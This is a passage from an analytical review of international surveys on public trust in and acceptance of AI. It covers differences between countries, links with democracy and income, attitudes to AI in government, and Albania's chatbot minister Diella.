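Both papers show a wide gap between regions. In the second, readiness was higher in the Arab-Islamic, Confucian-Asian, Sub-Saharan African and South Asian clusters than in English-speaking countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in the Nordic and Germanic clusters. In the Sub-Saharan African cluster, 62.5 percent of people would use an AI companion, nearly 30 points more than in the Nordic one. In the first paper, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were towards the top and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom towards the bottom.

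Among individuals, trust in online information was the strongest predictor. For the doctor statement, the predicted share agreeing rose from 30 percent among people one standard deviation below average in trust to 55 percent among those one standard deviation above. For every role, women were less willing than men to accept AI. The gap was 14.5 points for the doctor and 4.3 for the companion, and about the same size at every level of trust, optimism, anxiety and loneliness. These gender results agree with Sunstein and Reisch but not with the 20-country study of trust.

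### How much of the variation lies between countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues emphasise that national baselines differ by nearly 30 percentage points even after they adjust for trust, optimism, gender and the other predictors. In their model, however, nationality accounts for about 8 percent of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained, so it matters less than that gap might suggest.

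The 8 percent does not appear in the paper, but two published figures are enough to work it out. The model gives every person and every country a baseline of its own, on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of agreeing). The variance between countries on this scale is 0.541. The adjusted intraclass correlation, which is the share of the leftover variation that lies between persons and between countries together, is 0.52. In models of this kind, the remaining randomness in a yes-or-no answer has a conventional variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If P is the variance between persons, then:

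(0.541 + P) ÷ (0.541 + P + 3.29) = 0.52

Solving this gives P ≈ 3.02 and a total of about 6.85. The shares follow directly:

- Countries: 0.541 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 8 percent
- Persons within countries: 3.02 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 44 percent
- The rest: 3.29 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 48 percent

The predictors do not explain the last share, which covers the remaining differences between one person's answers to the four statements, including inconsistency. These figures imply that the whole model accounts for 58.9 percent of the variation, close to the published 58.5 percent.

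Nationality can account for only 8 percent of the variation in answers even when two countries differ by 30 points, because people within each country also disagree. Suppose 35 percent of people agree in one country and 65 percent in another of equal size. Each country is then 15 points from the overall average of 50 percent, so the variance between countries is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly is 0.25, so nationality accounts for 9 percent of the variation. Someone who knew only a respondent's nationality and guessed that country's majority answer would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

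The unadjusted percentages show the same pattern. For the doctor statement, the highest and lowest countries are 46 points apart, but the standard deviation across countries is 12 points. Nationality therefore accounts for 0.12² ÷ (0.453 × 0.547), or about 6 percent, of the variation in answers. For the mental-health statement, the gap is 53 points and nationality accounts for 11 percent of the variation. These gaps are between the two most extreme of the 35 countries, and most pairs are much closer.

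Nationality explains even less of the variation in fear, about 1 to 4 percent in Dong and colleagues' data. The variance was 13 to 37 between countries and roughly 1,000 between individuals.

A government needs the national average to know whether a majority of the public would accept AI diagnosis (65 percent) or only a minority (35 percent). A hospital that wants to know whether its next patient would accept it learns little from the patient's nationality and would do better to ask the patient.

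### What the country differences could mean

The 44 percent that lies between persons suggests that some people are generally open to AI in social roles and others are not. Consistent with this, Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a model with a single underlying tendency fitted the answers to all four statements well. But agreeing with any of the four statements means accepting AI, so a habit of agreeing readily would produce the same pattern. Differences in response style probably account for part of both the personal and the national shares. Adding a few statements where agreement means rejecting AI, such as "I would refuse a diagnosis made by an AI", would have helped to measure this.

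Comparing the two surveys gives another reason to be suspicious of the ratings. Saudi Arabia and India were among the most fearful countries in the first survey and among the most willing in the second, though India's position also varies in other studies. A habit of giving high ratings would produce this result. But people can also fear a technology and still be willing to use it, and the surveys asked about different jobs at different times. Yankouskaya and colleagues cite Egypt and France as examples of high and low willingness, but comparing these two countries across the surveys is impossible because Egypt was not in the first one.

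Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several other explanations for the country differences. People may be more willing to accept AI where they trust the institutions behind it, where doctors and teachers are scarce, or where governments present AI as a route to national progress. Stigma may make a private conversation with a chatbot attractive in some countries. "Tight" cultures, which enforce social norms strictly, may be more comfortable with rule-bound decisions. The study did not test any of these ideas, because its model contains no information about countries except their names. Dong and colleagues did test cultural looseness, and it did not predict fear. That weakens the explanation about tight cultures but does not rule it out, since fear and willingness are different measures.

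The scarcity explanation is worth testing directly, because it would change what the answers mean. Someone who lives hours from the nearest clinic may agree to an AI diagnosis because the alternative is no diagnosis, while someone with a family doctor nearby would be giving up a human doctor. The survey did not describe the alternative, so respondents had to imagine one, and what they imagined probably differed between Ghana and Sweden. A survey that offered everyone the same choice, such as an AI diagnosis today or a human doctor in two weeks, would show how much of the gap between countries remains.

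### Limits of the 2023 survey

All respondents were internet users, so the samples leave out much of the public in countries where many people were offline in 2023, such as Bangladesh and Pakistan. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that online samples may overstate willingness. This bias could also widen the measured gap between poorer countries and Europe.

The survey measured trust in online information, optimism and life satisfaction with one question each. Single questions are noisy measures, which makes predictors look weaker than they are. Adding the predictors reduced the variance between countries from 0.75 to 0.54, or by 28 percent. Better measures might have reduced it further, and some of the 8 percent now attributed to country would then be attributed to differences in trust.

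The description of the trust question is also contradictory. Yankouskaya and colleagues state that the scale ran from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust"), but also that higher scores indicate lower trust. If the second description were right and nobody had reversed the scores before the analysis, the strongest finding about individuals would be the opposite, and people who distrusted online information would be the most willing to accept an AI doctor. The first description is more plausible because it matches the scale's labels, but confirming it requires the raw data, which the team has made available.

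The King Abdulaziz Center for World Culture in Saudi Arabia, also called Ithra, sponsored the survey and ran it with the consultancy PSB Insights. The centre describes itself as part of the vision of the oil company Saudi Aramco, and Dolan reports that Aramco supported the survey. One of the six co-authors works at the centre. A Qatari research fund supported the publication, and the team declared no competing interests. Nothing in the results points to interference, but Saudi Arabia ranks among the most willing countries, and independent surveys with different sponsors would make that ranking more credible.

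## Trust in AI across 47 countries and its link with democracy and income

The 2023 survey of 35 countries found people in richer countries less willing to accept AI in social roles. A later survey found a similar pattern for trust in AI in general. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG.

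### Trust, acceptance and use

A panel company recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people per country and matched each sample to national statistics on age, gender and region. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent questions about one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. They described the healthcare and human resources systems as tools that doctors and managers use to inform their decisions, so a person made the final decision.

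The table compares emerging and advanced economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them.

| Measure | What respondents rated | Answers counted | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to rely on AI, share information with it and trust it (seven questions) | At least "somewhat willing" | 57% | 39% |
| Trustworthiness | Whether AI is accurate, safe and ethical (nine questions) | At least "somewhat agree" | 69% | 52% |
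| Acceptance | How far they accept or approve of the use of AI (one question) | At least "moderately" | 84% | 65% |
| Use | How often they intentionally use AI tools | At least every few months | 80% | 58% |

The acceptance figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Across all 47 countries, 72 percent accepted AI at least moderately, but only 33 percent accepted it "highly" or "completely". Forty-six percent were willing to trust AI, 35 percent were unwilling and 19 percent were neither. The report combines the last two groups when it says that 54 percent of people are "wary" of trusting AI, so this figure does not mean that most people distrust it.

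Within a country, the share of people who trust AI can differ widely from the share who use it. In Hungary 54 percent of people trusted AI and 50 percent used it, while in Lithuania 34 percent trusted it and 69 percent used it. Respondents trusted AI most in healthcare (52 percent) and least in human resources (42 percent), and healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries.

Trust was highest in Nigeria (79 percent), India (76 percent) and Egypt (71 percent), and lowest in Finland (25 percent) and Japan (28 percent). Trust levels in emerging and advanced economies overlap, however. More people trusted AI in Norway (54 percent) than in Poland (41 percent), which counts as an emerging economy. Norway and Finland, both rich, democratic Nordic countries, are 29 points apart, more than the 18-point gap between the averages for emerging and advanced economies.

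### Democracy scores and attitudes to AI

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested whether political systems help explain these differences. They compared the 47 national averages from Gillespie and colleagues with the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 based on 60 indicators, such as fair elections and civil liberties.

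People in more democratic countries trusted and accepted AI less. Democracy scores alone accounted for 47 percent of the variation between countries in trust, 49 percent in acceptance and 60 percent in perceived trustworthiness. The researchers then added other national characteristics to see how much of the link remained. The table shows how much each rating changes with one extra point on the Democracy Index. Acceptance was rated from 1 to 5, and trust and perceived trustworthiness from 1 to 7. "ns" means not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

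| What the model holds constant | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Sociodemographics | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 (ns) |
| AI literacy | −0.034 (ns) | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| Both | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 (ns) |
| Both, with democracy scores from 2017 | −0.034 | −0.063 | −0.044 (ns) |
| Both, plus individualism (42 countries) | −0.067 | −0.058 | −0.065 (ns) |
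| Both, without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | −0.068 | −0.098 | −0.076 (ns) |

Without controls, a country five points higher on the index, roughly the distance from a partly authoritarian system to a full democracy, has an average trust rating 0.9 points lower. With both sets of controls, the difference is 0.2 points. For comparison, India's average trust rating is 5.2 and Finland's is 3.2.

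Each control weakens a particular alternative explanation:

- The sociodemographic controls are the share of women, average age, four levels of education and national income per person. Since some of the link remains, differences in these are unlikely to explain all of it.
- AI literacy covers how much people feel they know about AI, how well they think they can use it and whether they have had training. It removes most of the link, but it is hard to interpret. People who trust AI may use it more and so feel more competent, in which case the control removes part of what it should leave in.
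- The 2017 scores predate the AI boom, so AI cannot have changed them. They do not rule out older causes, such as a country's history or its media, that shaped both its politics and its people's attitudes.
- The individualism index measures how far a society puts personal autonomy before loyalty to the group. Cultural differences of this kind do not seem to produce the link, although the index covers only 42 of the countries.

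The evidence is weakest for trust itself. With both sets of controls, the margin of error runs from about −0.11 to +0.02, so the data fit either a clear negative link or none. When the researchers used scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, the link with trust was significant even with the same controls.

Forty-seven countries are too few to separate the effects of many characteristics that occur together. The full model includes 11, or about one for every four countries. Income, education and democracy tend to go together, so a few unusual countries can determine which of them appears to matter. Neighbouring countries resemble each other, which leaves fewer than 47 independent cases. The survey team also chose countries partly for their leadership in AI. Surveying more people in each country would not solve any of these problems.

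A comparison of national averages also cannot show that democracy makes people sceptical of AI, or that a person with democratic values trusts AI less. The influence could even run from AI to politics. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study by Chu and colleagues that links greater use of AI with more authoritarian outcomes. In two experiments in *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026), British and American participants who saw AI presented as replacing jobs reported less trust in democracy than those who saw it presented as creating jobs. But this effect would make negative views of AI more common where support for democracy is weak, which is the opposite of the pattern across countries.

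Because Kiss and Rosa-García reused the survey data, their result does not independently confirm the gap between emerging and advanced economies. They cite one separate test, in which Pham and colleagues surveyed 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in "flawed" democracies had more positive attitudes to AI than people in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions.

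### Income and expected gain

People in poorer countries may welcome AI because they have more to gain from it. In the 47-country survey, 90 percent of people in emerging economies expected AI to bring benefits, compared with 79 percent in advanced ones. Expected benefits predicted trust much more strongly than perceived risks did. Gillespie and colleagues, like Yankouskaya and colleagues, suggest that people may value AI more where doctors are scarce.

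Trust in AI tends to be lower in richer countries, but national wealth alone does not explain the pattern. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have high incomes per person, yet 65 and 62 percent of their respondents trusted AI. Individual income showed the opposite relationship, with people who placed themselves in a high income group about twice as likely to trust AI as those who placed themselves in a low one. Dong and colleagues had found no link between national income and fear of AI.

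Democracy and economic status explain some of the same differences in trust and acceptance. Without controls, the average trust rating is 0.64 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for democracy scores, this gap fell by 45 percent, to 0.35, and the gap in acceptance fell by 35 percent. Controlling for economic status also weakened the link with democracy, so the data do not clearly show which of the two matters more.

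### Age and familiarity

Younger people trust AI more, and emerging economies have younger populations. The average respondent was 35 in Costa Rica and Saudi Arabia and 53 in Japan. But the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. Norway's respondents were on average 13 years older than Costa Rica's, yet trust was about the same (54 and 52 percent).

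Familiarity with AI is a more likely explanation. Half the people in emerging economies reported some training in AI, compared with 32 percent in advanced ones, and people with training were almost twice as likely to trust it. Training and trust probably reinforce each other.

Trust in AI does not always rise as more people use it. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent in two years, while the share of the public willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent. Familiarity may still help explain why trust is higher in some countries than in others at a given time.

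### Deference to authority

Power distance, a term from Hofstede, is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal. People who rarely question a doctor or an official might also defer to a machine. Kiss and Rosa-García propose a related explanation: people who live under opaque institutions get used to unexplained decisions, and so tolerate AI systems whose decisions cannot be explained. They also cite a theory that people tend to defend the institutions they live under.

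No one has directly tested either idea in the 47 countries. The researchers considered using Hofstede's scores but rejected them because they covered too few of the countries. Acceptance of unequal power did not predict fear of AI in Dong and colleagues' data. The opposite effect is also possible, because someone who already feels unable to question a doctor may be even more uneasy about a machine whose reasoning is hidden.

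Studies of individuals have found mixed links between authoritarianism and support for AI. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) measured right-wing authoritarianism, a trait that includes deference to authority, in 472 people in Serbia. Higher scores were associated with more negative attitudes to ChatGPT among men and more positive ones among women. They also cite a study by Asbrock and colleagues, which found that authoritarian people strongly favoured AI for surveillance but were only slightly more favourable to self-driving cars. Deference may therefore increase support for AI that enforces order without increasing support for AI in general.

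### Media coverage and self-censorship

Media coverage of AI may be more positive in some countries than in others, but neither study measured it. If positive coverage explained the gap in trust, people in emerging economies should be less aware of the risks. But the published national scores for concern about risks average 3.45 out of 5 in both emerging and advanced economies. China and Japan have the lowest scores (3.1 each), although their media and their levels of trust in AI are very different.

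People under authoritarian rule may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all have high trust and rate the risks slightly below average (3.1 to 3.3), which would fit either self-censorship or real contentment. However, the link with democracy became stronger when Kiss and Rosa-García left these four countries out, so self-censorship there cannot be the whole explanation. Nigeria and India, which have the highest trust, are not among the four.

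A list experiment could test for self-censorship. Respondents would say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half would see one extra statement that criticises AI. The difference between the two groups' averages would show what share of respondents agree with the criticism without revealing any individual's answer.

### Response style and online panels

People in emerging economies report more trust in AI, more acceptance of it and higher expected benefits than people in advanced economies. A habit of giving high ratings would not fully explain this, because it would also raise concern about risks, which is equal in the two groups. Expected benefits average 3.8 out of 5 in emerging economies and 3.3 in advanced ones. Subtracting the risk score from the benefit score cancels any uniform habit of rating high and gives +0.4 for emerging economies and −0.1 for advanced ones.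 The difference in attitudes is therefore probably real, although response style may exaggerate the separate scores.

Response style may also inflate the apparent importance of institutions. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of trust, the strongest predictor by far was a combination of confidence in organisations that use AI and a belief that current laws make AI safe. The full model explained 79 percent of the variation in trust between individuals. But 83 percent of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their country, and 43 percent considered the current laws adequate, so at least 26 percent must have considered the laws adequate without knowing of any. Their approval may largely reflect general goodwill towards AI or a habit of agreeing, either of which would also raise their trust ratings.

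Online panels are a more serious problem in poorer countries. Among Indian respondents, 87 percent had a university degree, compared with 31 percent in Germany. The samples from China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than those countries' populations, and 68 percent of respondents in the United Arab Emirates were men. Gillespie and colleagues controlled for education, but the Indian sample included only about 130 people without a degree, all from an online panel, so the controls cannot account for the views of people who are offline.

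If the Indian panel represents only half of the country's adults, and the other half trust AI as little as Finns do, national trust would be about 50 percent (half of 76 plus half of 25). India would then no longer lead Norway, but it would still be above the 39 percent average for advanced economies. To bring India down to 39 percent, the panel would have to represent only about a quarter of adults. The bias could therefore easily change the ranking of countries, but it would have to be extreme to erase India's gap with advanced economies.

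### Trust in AI and preference for a machine

Respondents to the trust questions did not choose between a machine and a person, and those who rated AI in healthcare had read that a doctor would be using it. Nigeria's 79 percent is therefore not the share of Nigerians who would accept full automation. When Kaiser and colleagues asked people in six countries to choose, a strong majority in each preferred the human.

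The closest the 47-country survey came to such a choice was a question for employees about managerial decisions, such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. They picked the balance between humans and AI that they found most acceptable:

| Balance of human and AI involvement | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 14% |
| 75% human, 25% AI | 45% |
| 50% human, 50% AI | 29% |
| 25% human, 75% AI | 10% |
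| AI only | 2% |

Although 53 percent of employees were willing to trust AI at work, 59 percent wanted humans to have most or all of the say in decisions at work. The percentages do not show who would have the final word. An even split between humans and AI could mean that an algorithm recommends and a manager decides, or that the algorithm decides half the cases alone.

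## Government decisions, corruption and trust in officials

Employees in the 47-country survey wanted humans to have most of the say over hiring and pay. But they usually know their manager, while an official who decides on a permit, a benefit or a public contract is often a stranger, and in some places expects a bribe. People who distrust the official may object less to a decision by a machine, or even prefer it.

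Noah Castelo argued in *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024) that people are less averse to algorithms when they perceive corruption. They may still prefer a human, so the finding does not imply that people in corrupt systems want machines in charge. Some people also gain from a decision-maker who bends the rules. Liu, Häubl and Castelo report, in an article due to appear in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, that people with weaker applications are less receptive to evaluation by an algorithm. Someone with a cousin in the planning office may likewise be less receptive to software that issues building permits.

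The effect should also depend on who controls the machine. Software that applies fixed rules cannot take a bribe from an applicant, but the ministry that buys it can write rules that favour its friends. People who distrust clerks therefore have a reason to prefer the machine, but those who distrust the ministry have a reason to reject both the clerk and the machine. The available evidence comes from an experiment in which nobody controlled the algorithm for their own benefit, surveys about government use of AI, and a country that gave a chatbot the title of minister.

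### Dividing money between strangers

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether possible bias in a human decision-maker makes people more likely to choose a machine. Their participants mostly chose an algorithm to redistribute money. The online experiment involved 212 people from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool, 98 percent of them students, with an average age of 26. Twenty acted as human decision-makers, and the other 192 made six choices each.

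Participants first earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired them, showed both people all the tokens, and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute them. If the two disagreed, the choice was made at random. The human was an uninvolved participant who was paid a flat 10 euros and told to make a fair decision.

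The algorithm imitated the judgments of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76 percent of those people had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76 percent probability.

To create a possible bias, the researchers had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings at the start. Even such a trivial choice can lead people to favour others who made the same one. Some participants learned which painting their partner and the human decision-maker had picked, so they could guess whom the human might favour. Others did not learn these choices.

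| What participants knew | Share of choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the paintings | 63.3% |
| The human was likely to favour them | 63.4% |
| The human was likely to favour their partner | 64.6% |

The possible bias made practically no difference, yet in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, knowing which way a human was biased had moved choices by 44 points. The two results are compatible if a shared taste in paintings is too weak a reason to expect favouritism. The human decision-makers in Hamburg also had nothing to gain, unlike a corrupt official. The Hamburg experiment is therefore evidence that a faint suspicion of bias is not enough to make people choose a machine, but it did not test corruption.

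Most participants chose the algorithm, which may partly reflect a preference for many opinions over one. They were choosing between a single anonymous stranger and a program based on the views of several hundred people. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that fear of one person's whims explains the result, because participants' attitudes to risk were unrelated to their choices.

After all six rounds, participants saw the decisions, learned whether a human or the algorithm had made each one, and rated how happy they were with it and how fair it was. They were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, regardless of how the money was finally divided. They reacted most strongly against decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, which made up 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 percent of the humans'. The algorithm was less consistent because it drew its decision separately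 for each type of token, so it might reward effort but ignore talent.

Participants made every choice before seeing any results, so disappointing results could not affect their choices. People who deal with a tax office every year can change their minds, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research did after watching a model make mistakes. Majority support for an algorithm in advance is therefore weak evidence that the same people will accept its decisions later.

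### What people expect from government AI

Unlike the Hamburg students, people who think about AI in government have to consider whose interests it serves, and many are pessimistic. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) presents results from the 2025 OECD Trust Survey of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries and several candidates for membership. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The OECD counted ratings of 6 or more as confident.

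| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were most confident about better services, and the OECD also counted the most government uses of AI in that area, 45 out of 200. Only about a third expected fair treatment, the outcome that matters most for the corruption argument.

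The OECD also counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about. Thirty-five percent were confident about none, 25 percent about one or two, 19 percent about three or four, and 22 percent about five or six. The OECD calls those confident about none "very skeptical", but the label is too strong for some of them. About a quarter of the answers to each question were a neutral 5 or "don't know", and neither counts as confident. Someone who answered "don't know" six times is in the same group as someone who expects AI to fail in every respect.

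This uncertainty is understandable, because half the respondents had only a general idea of what AI is and 8 percent were not familiar with it at all. The survey briefly explained AI to them, mentioning voice assistants and personalised recommendations, and then asked about the future. Opinion was more favourable when the OECD asked about a more specific use in 2024. Forty percent thought that using AI to help process applications for social programmes would be good for users, 25 percent thought it would not, and 30 percent were unsure.

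Distrust of officials does not seem to make people welcome machines, since the groups with the most reason for distrust are less optimistic about them. Among people who feel they may face discrimination, 40 percent were confident about none of the outcomes, 5 points more than average. People with financial worries were also more sceptical than others. Both groups tend to trust their national government less as well. They may expect a machine to treat them as officials already do, and a Dutch scandal gives them reason to. An algorithm used by the government led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or a migrant background.

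Scepticism rises from 24 percent among people under 30 to 41 percent among those aged 50 or over, although older people trust their government slightly more. The OECD suggests that unfamiliarity with AI, rather than trust in institutions, explains the age gap.

People seem to have less confidence in public agencies when those agencies use AI. Fifty-two percent thought a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but 32 percent were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information. The comparison is rough, since an agency that uses data only for legitimate purposes can still lose it to hackers.

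### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where many people trust the government are not necessarily more optimistic than others. Both can be true because a pattern among individuals need not appear when comparing national averages.

Suppose 80 percent of people in country A trust their government and 40 percent do in country B. The shares of optimists below are invented.

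| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 80% | 40% |
| Optimists among those who trust it | 45% | 55% |
| Optimists among those who do not | 20% | 30% |
| Optimists in the whole population | 36 + 4 = 40% | 22 + 18 = 40% |

In both countries, trusting people are 25 percentage points more likely to be optimistic than other people. The share of trusting people is 40 points higher in country A, which on its own would make its share of optimists 10 points higher (0.4 × 25). But people in country B are 10 points more likely to be optimistic than equally trusting people in A, so the two countries have the same share of optimists overall.

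National factors such as good digital services, a younger population or enthusiastic media coverage could make people in one country more optimistic about AI than equally trusting people in another. Corruption could have the same effect. If officials often take bribes, even people who trust the government fairly well may think a machine would be an improvement. Distrust could then make a country more open to AI overall, even though distrustful people there are less open than their neighbours.

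The OECD's statistical analysis cannot test this, because it controls for country and so compares people only with others in their own country. Within countries, confidence was most strongly linked to a belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who held this belief were, on average, confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people. Trust in the national government and the civil service was also linked to greater confidence, but less strongly.

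Some of these links probably reflect general confidence in government or a habit of giving high ratings. For example, people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more outcomes, although emissions have nothing to do with whether an algorithm treats people fairly. The OECD's explanation is that both climate policy and AI require a government that can handle long-term or fast-moving problems. In either case, respondents seem to have judged the government at least as much as the technology.

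Confidence in regulation also seems to match the country pattern better than trust in general does. More than 40 percent of people had low confidence in government AI in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria, which is a candidate for OECD membership. The OECD names five countries where belief in appropriate regulation was particularly low, between 26 and 33 percent, and four of them are on that list: Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Slovakia. Korea and Switzerland were notably positive about government AI, and at least 54 percent in both expected appropriate regulation. However, this compares only a few extreme cases. Norway's place among the sceptics is surprising, since 54 percent of Norwegians trusted AI in general in the 47-country survey. Estonia's is also odd, because its government launched an AI assistant for public services as early as 2022.

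### Chatbots and elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, runs Global Dialogues, online rounds in which about 1,000 people in some 70 countries answer questions and vote on each other's statements. These surveys seem to show that people trust machines more than politicians. The best-known result is that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the project has attached that number to three different claims in its publications.

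- According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an outside account of the May 2025 round, 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so.
- The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, its index for 2025, gives 58 percent as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives.
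- The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, gives 58 percent as the share who think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives.

The third version is almost certainly a mistake, because the project's other publications report 36.6 to 38 percent agreement with that statement. The second version is probably a loose paraphrase of the first, because the 58 percent for chatbots and the 28 percent for officials are separate ratings. Based on those ratings, at least 30 percent of people trusted their chatbot but not elected officials (58 − 28). The share could be as high as 58 percent, but only if nobody trusted both.

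The 50 percent figure answers the same question as the first version but covers more people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, it is the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, and a footnote explains that the findings combine the rounds of March, May and August 2025. Together these had 3,076 participants, of whom 1,058 took part in May. If 58 percent trusted their chatbot in May and 50 percent did overall, the average for March and August must have been about 46 percent:

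(0.50 × 3,076 − 0.58 × 1,058) ÷ 2,018 ≈ 0.46

Both figures can be right if 58 percent is the result of one favourable round and 50 percent is the average of three. But this does not fully explain why trust in chatbots is 55 percent in the 2025 index and 56.6 percent according to Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, who also reports that 15.5 percent distrust them. Recounting the project's published raw answers would settle the matter. Until then, "between 50 and 58 percent" is the safest summary for 2025. People trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than chatbots.

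Trusting AI in this way is not the same as wanting to be governed by it. In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4 percent chose a human who does so. Another 49.7 percent wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision themselves. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

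Participants were therefore rejecting rule by others more than rule by machines. Nearly half said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Similarly, in the OECD's survey, 40 percent of people believed that elected officials "do not care about people like me". Such people would gain more influence from an AI that explains decisions than from one that makes them, which would be another authority they could not influence.

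Answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the alternative is a longer meeting in person, 33 percent of participants would prefer an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules. That is far more than the 3.7 percent for the other option that lets the machine decide, but the 33 percent option mentions speed and existing rules, and its alternative is a long meeting. People may accept a machine that applies rules they regard as settled and still refuse to let it choose between competing interests.

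Press coverage has blurred the difference between help and delegation. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reacts with alarm to the idea that people would let an AI agent set tax policy or grant liquor licences, but participants were asked what kind of help they wanted. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8 percent chose help from an AI and 28 percent chose help from a human. The article also reports that almost 40 percent of participants thought an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31 percent thought a person would.

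These results cannot be used to rank countries. A round of 1,103 people in 69 countries averages about 16 people per country. Combining the three rounds of 2025 would raise the average only to about 44, less than half the 96 per country in the 20-country study of trust. The participants are also unusual, since the project recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67 percent are under 35. The project describes the dialogues as a way to see regional patterns, not as a nationally representative poll.

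### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania is the most prominent case of a government offering a machine as a remedy for corrupt officials. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and announced that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, which he promised would be free of corruption. On paper, the plan would fully automate an area in which officials award large sums and can take bribes for doing so.

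Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's digital systems, built the chatbot Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before the government made it a minister, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. The promotion changed Diella's title and announced task, but it did not give a language model that answers citizens' questions the ability to compare bids, check suppliers and defend its choice in court.

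A year later, the government still described AI in procurement as a goal. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* is an undated announcement that was online in September 2026. In it, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says the government aims to include AI in public procurement by the autumn of the following year. Her stated aims are automation, lower costs and more transparency. She spoke at the signing of an agreement under which UNOPS, a United Nations agency, will give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical support. Much of that support concerns ordinary administration, such as internal controls and bringing procurement practice closer to international standards.

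By mid-November 2026, Diella's visible role was as a presenter. It introduced a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and the government promoted the reform as less bureaucratic and more transparent. In 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, Rama announces a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which will join Diella in the new system. The word "assistant" suggests advice or at most a hybrid decision, far less than the delegation Rama had announced.

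ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the chatbot's first anniversary that prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed it for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation is unproven and does not imply that Diella itself rigged a tender, but it illustrates a weakness in using software to prevent corruption. Software can remove a clerk's discretion over who wins a contract, but people still write the specifications, set the criteria, supply the data and hire the company that maintains the system. If those people are corrupt, the machine makes their choices look neutral.

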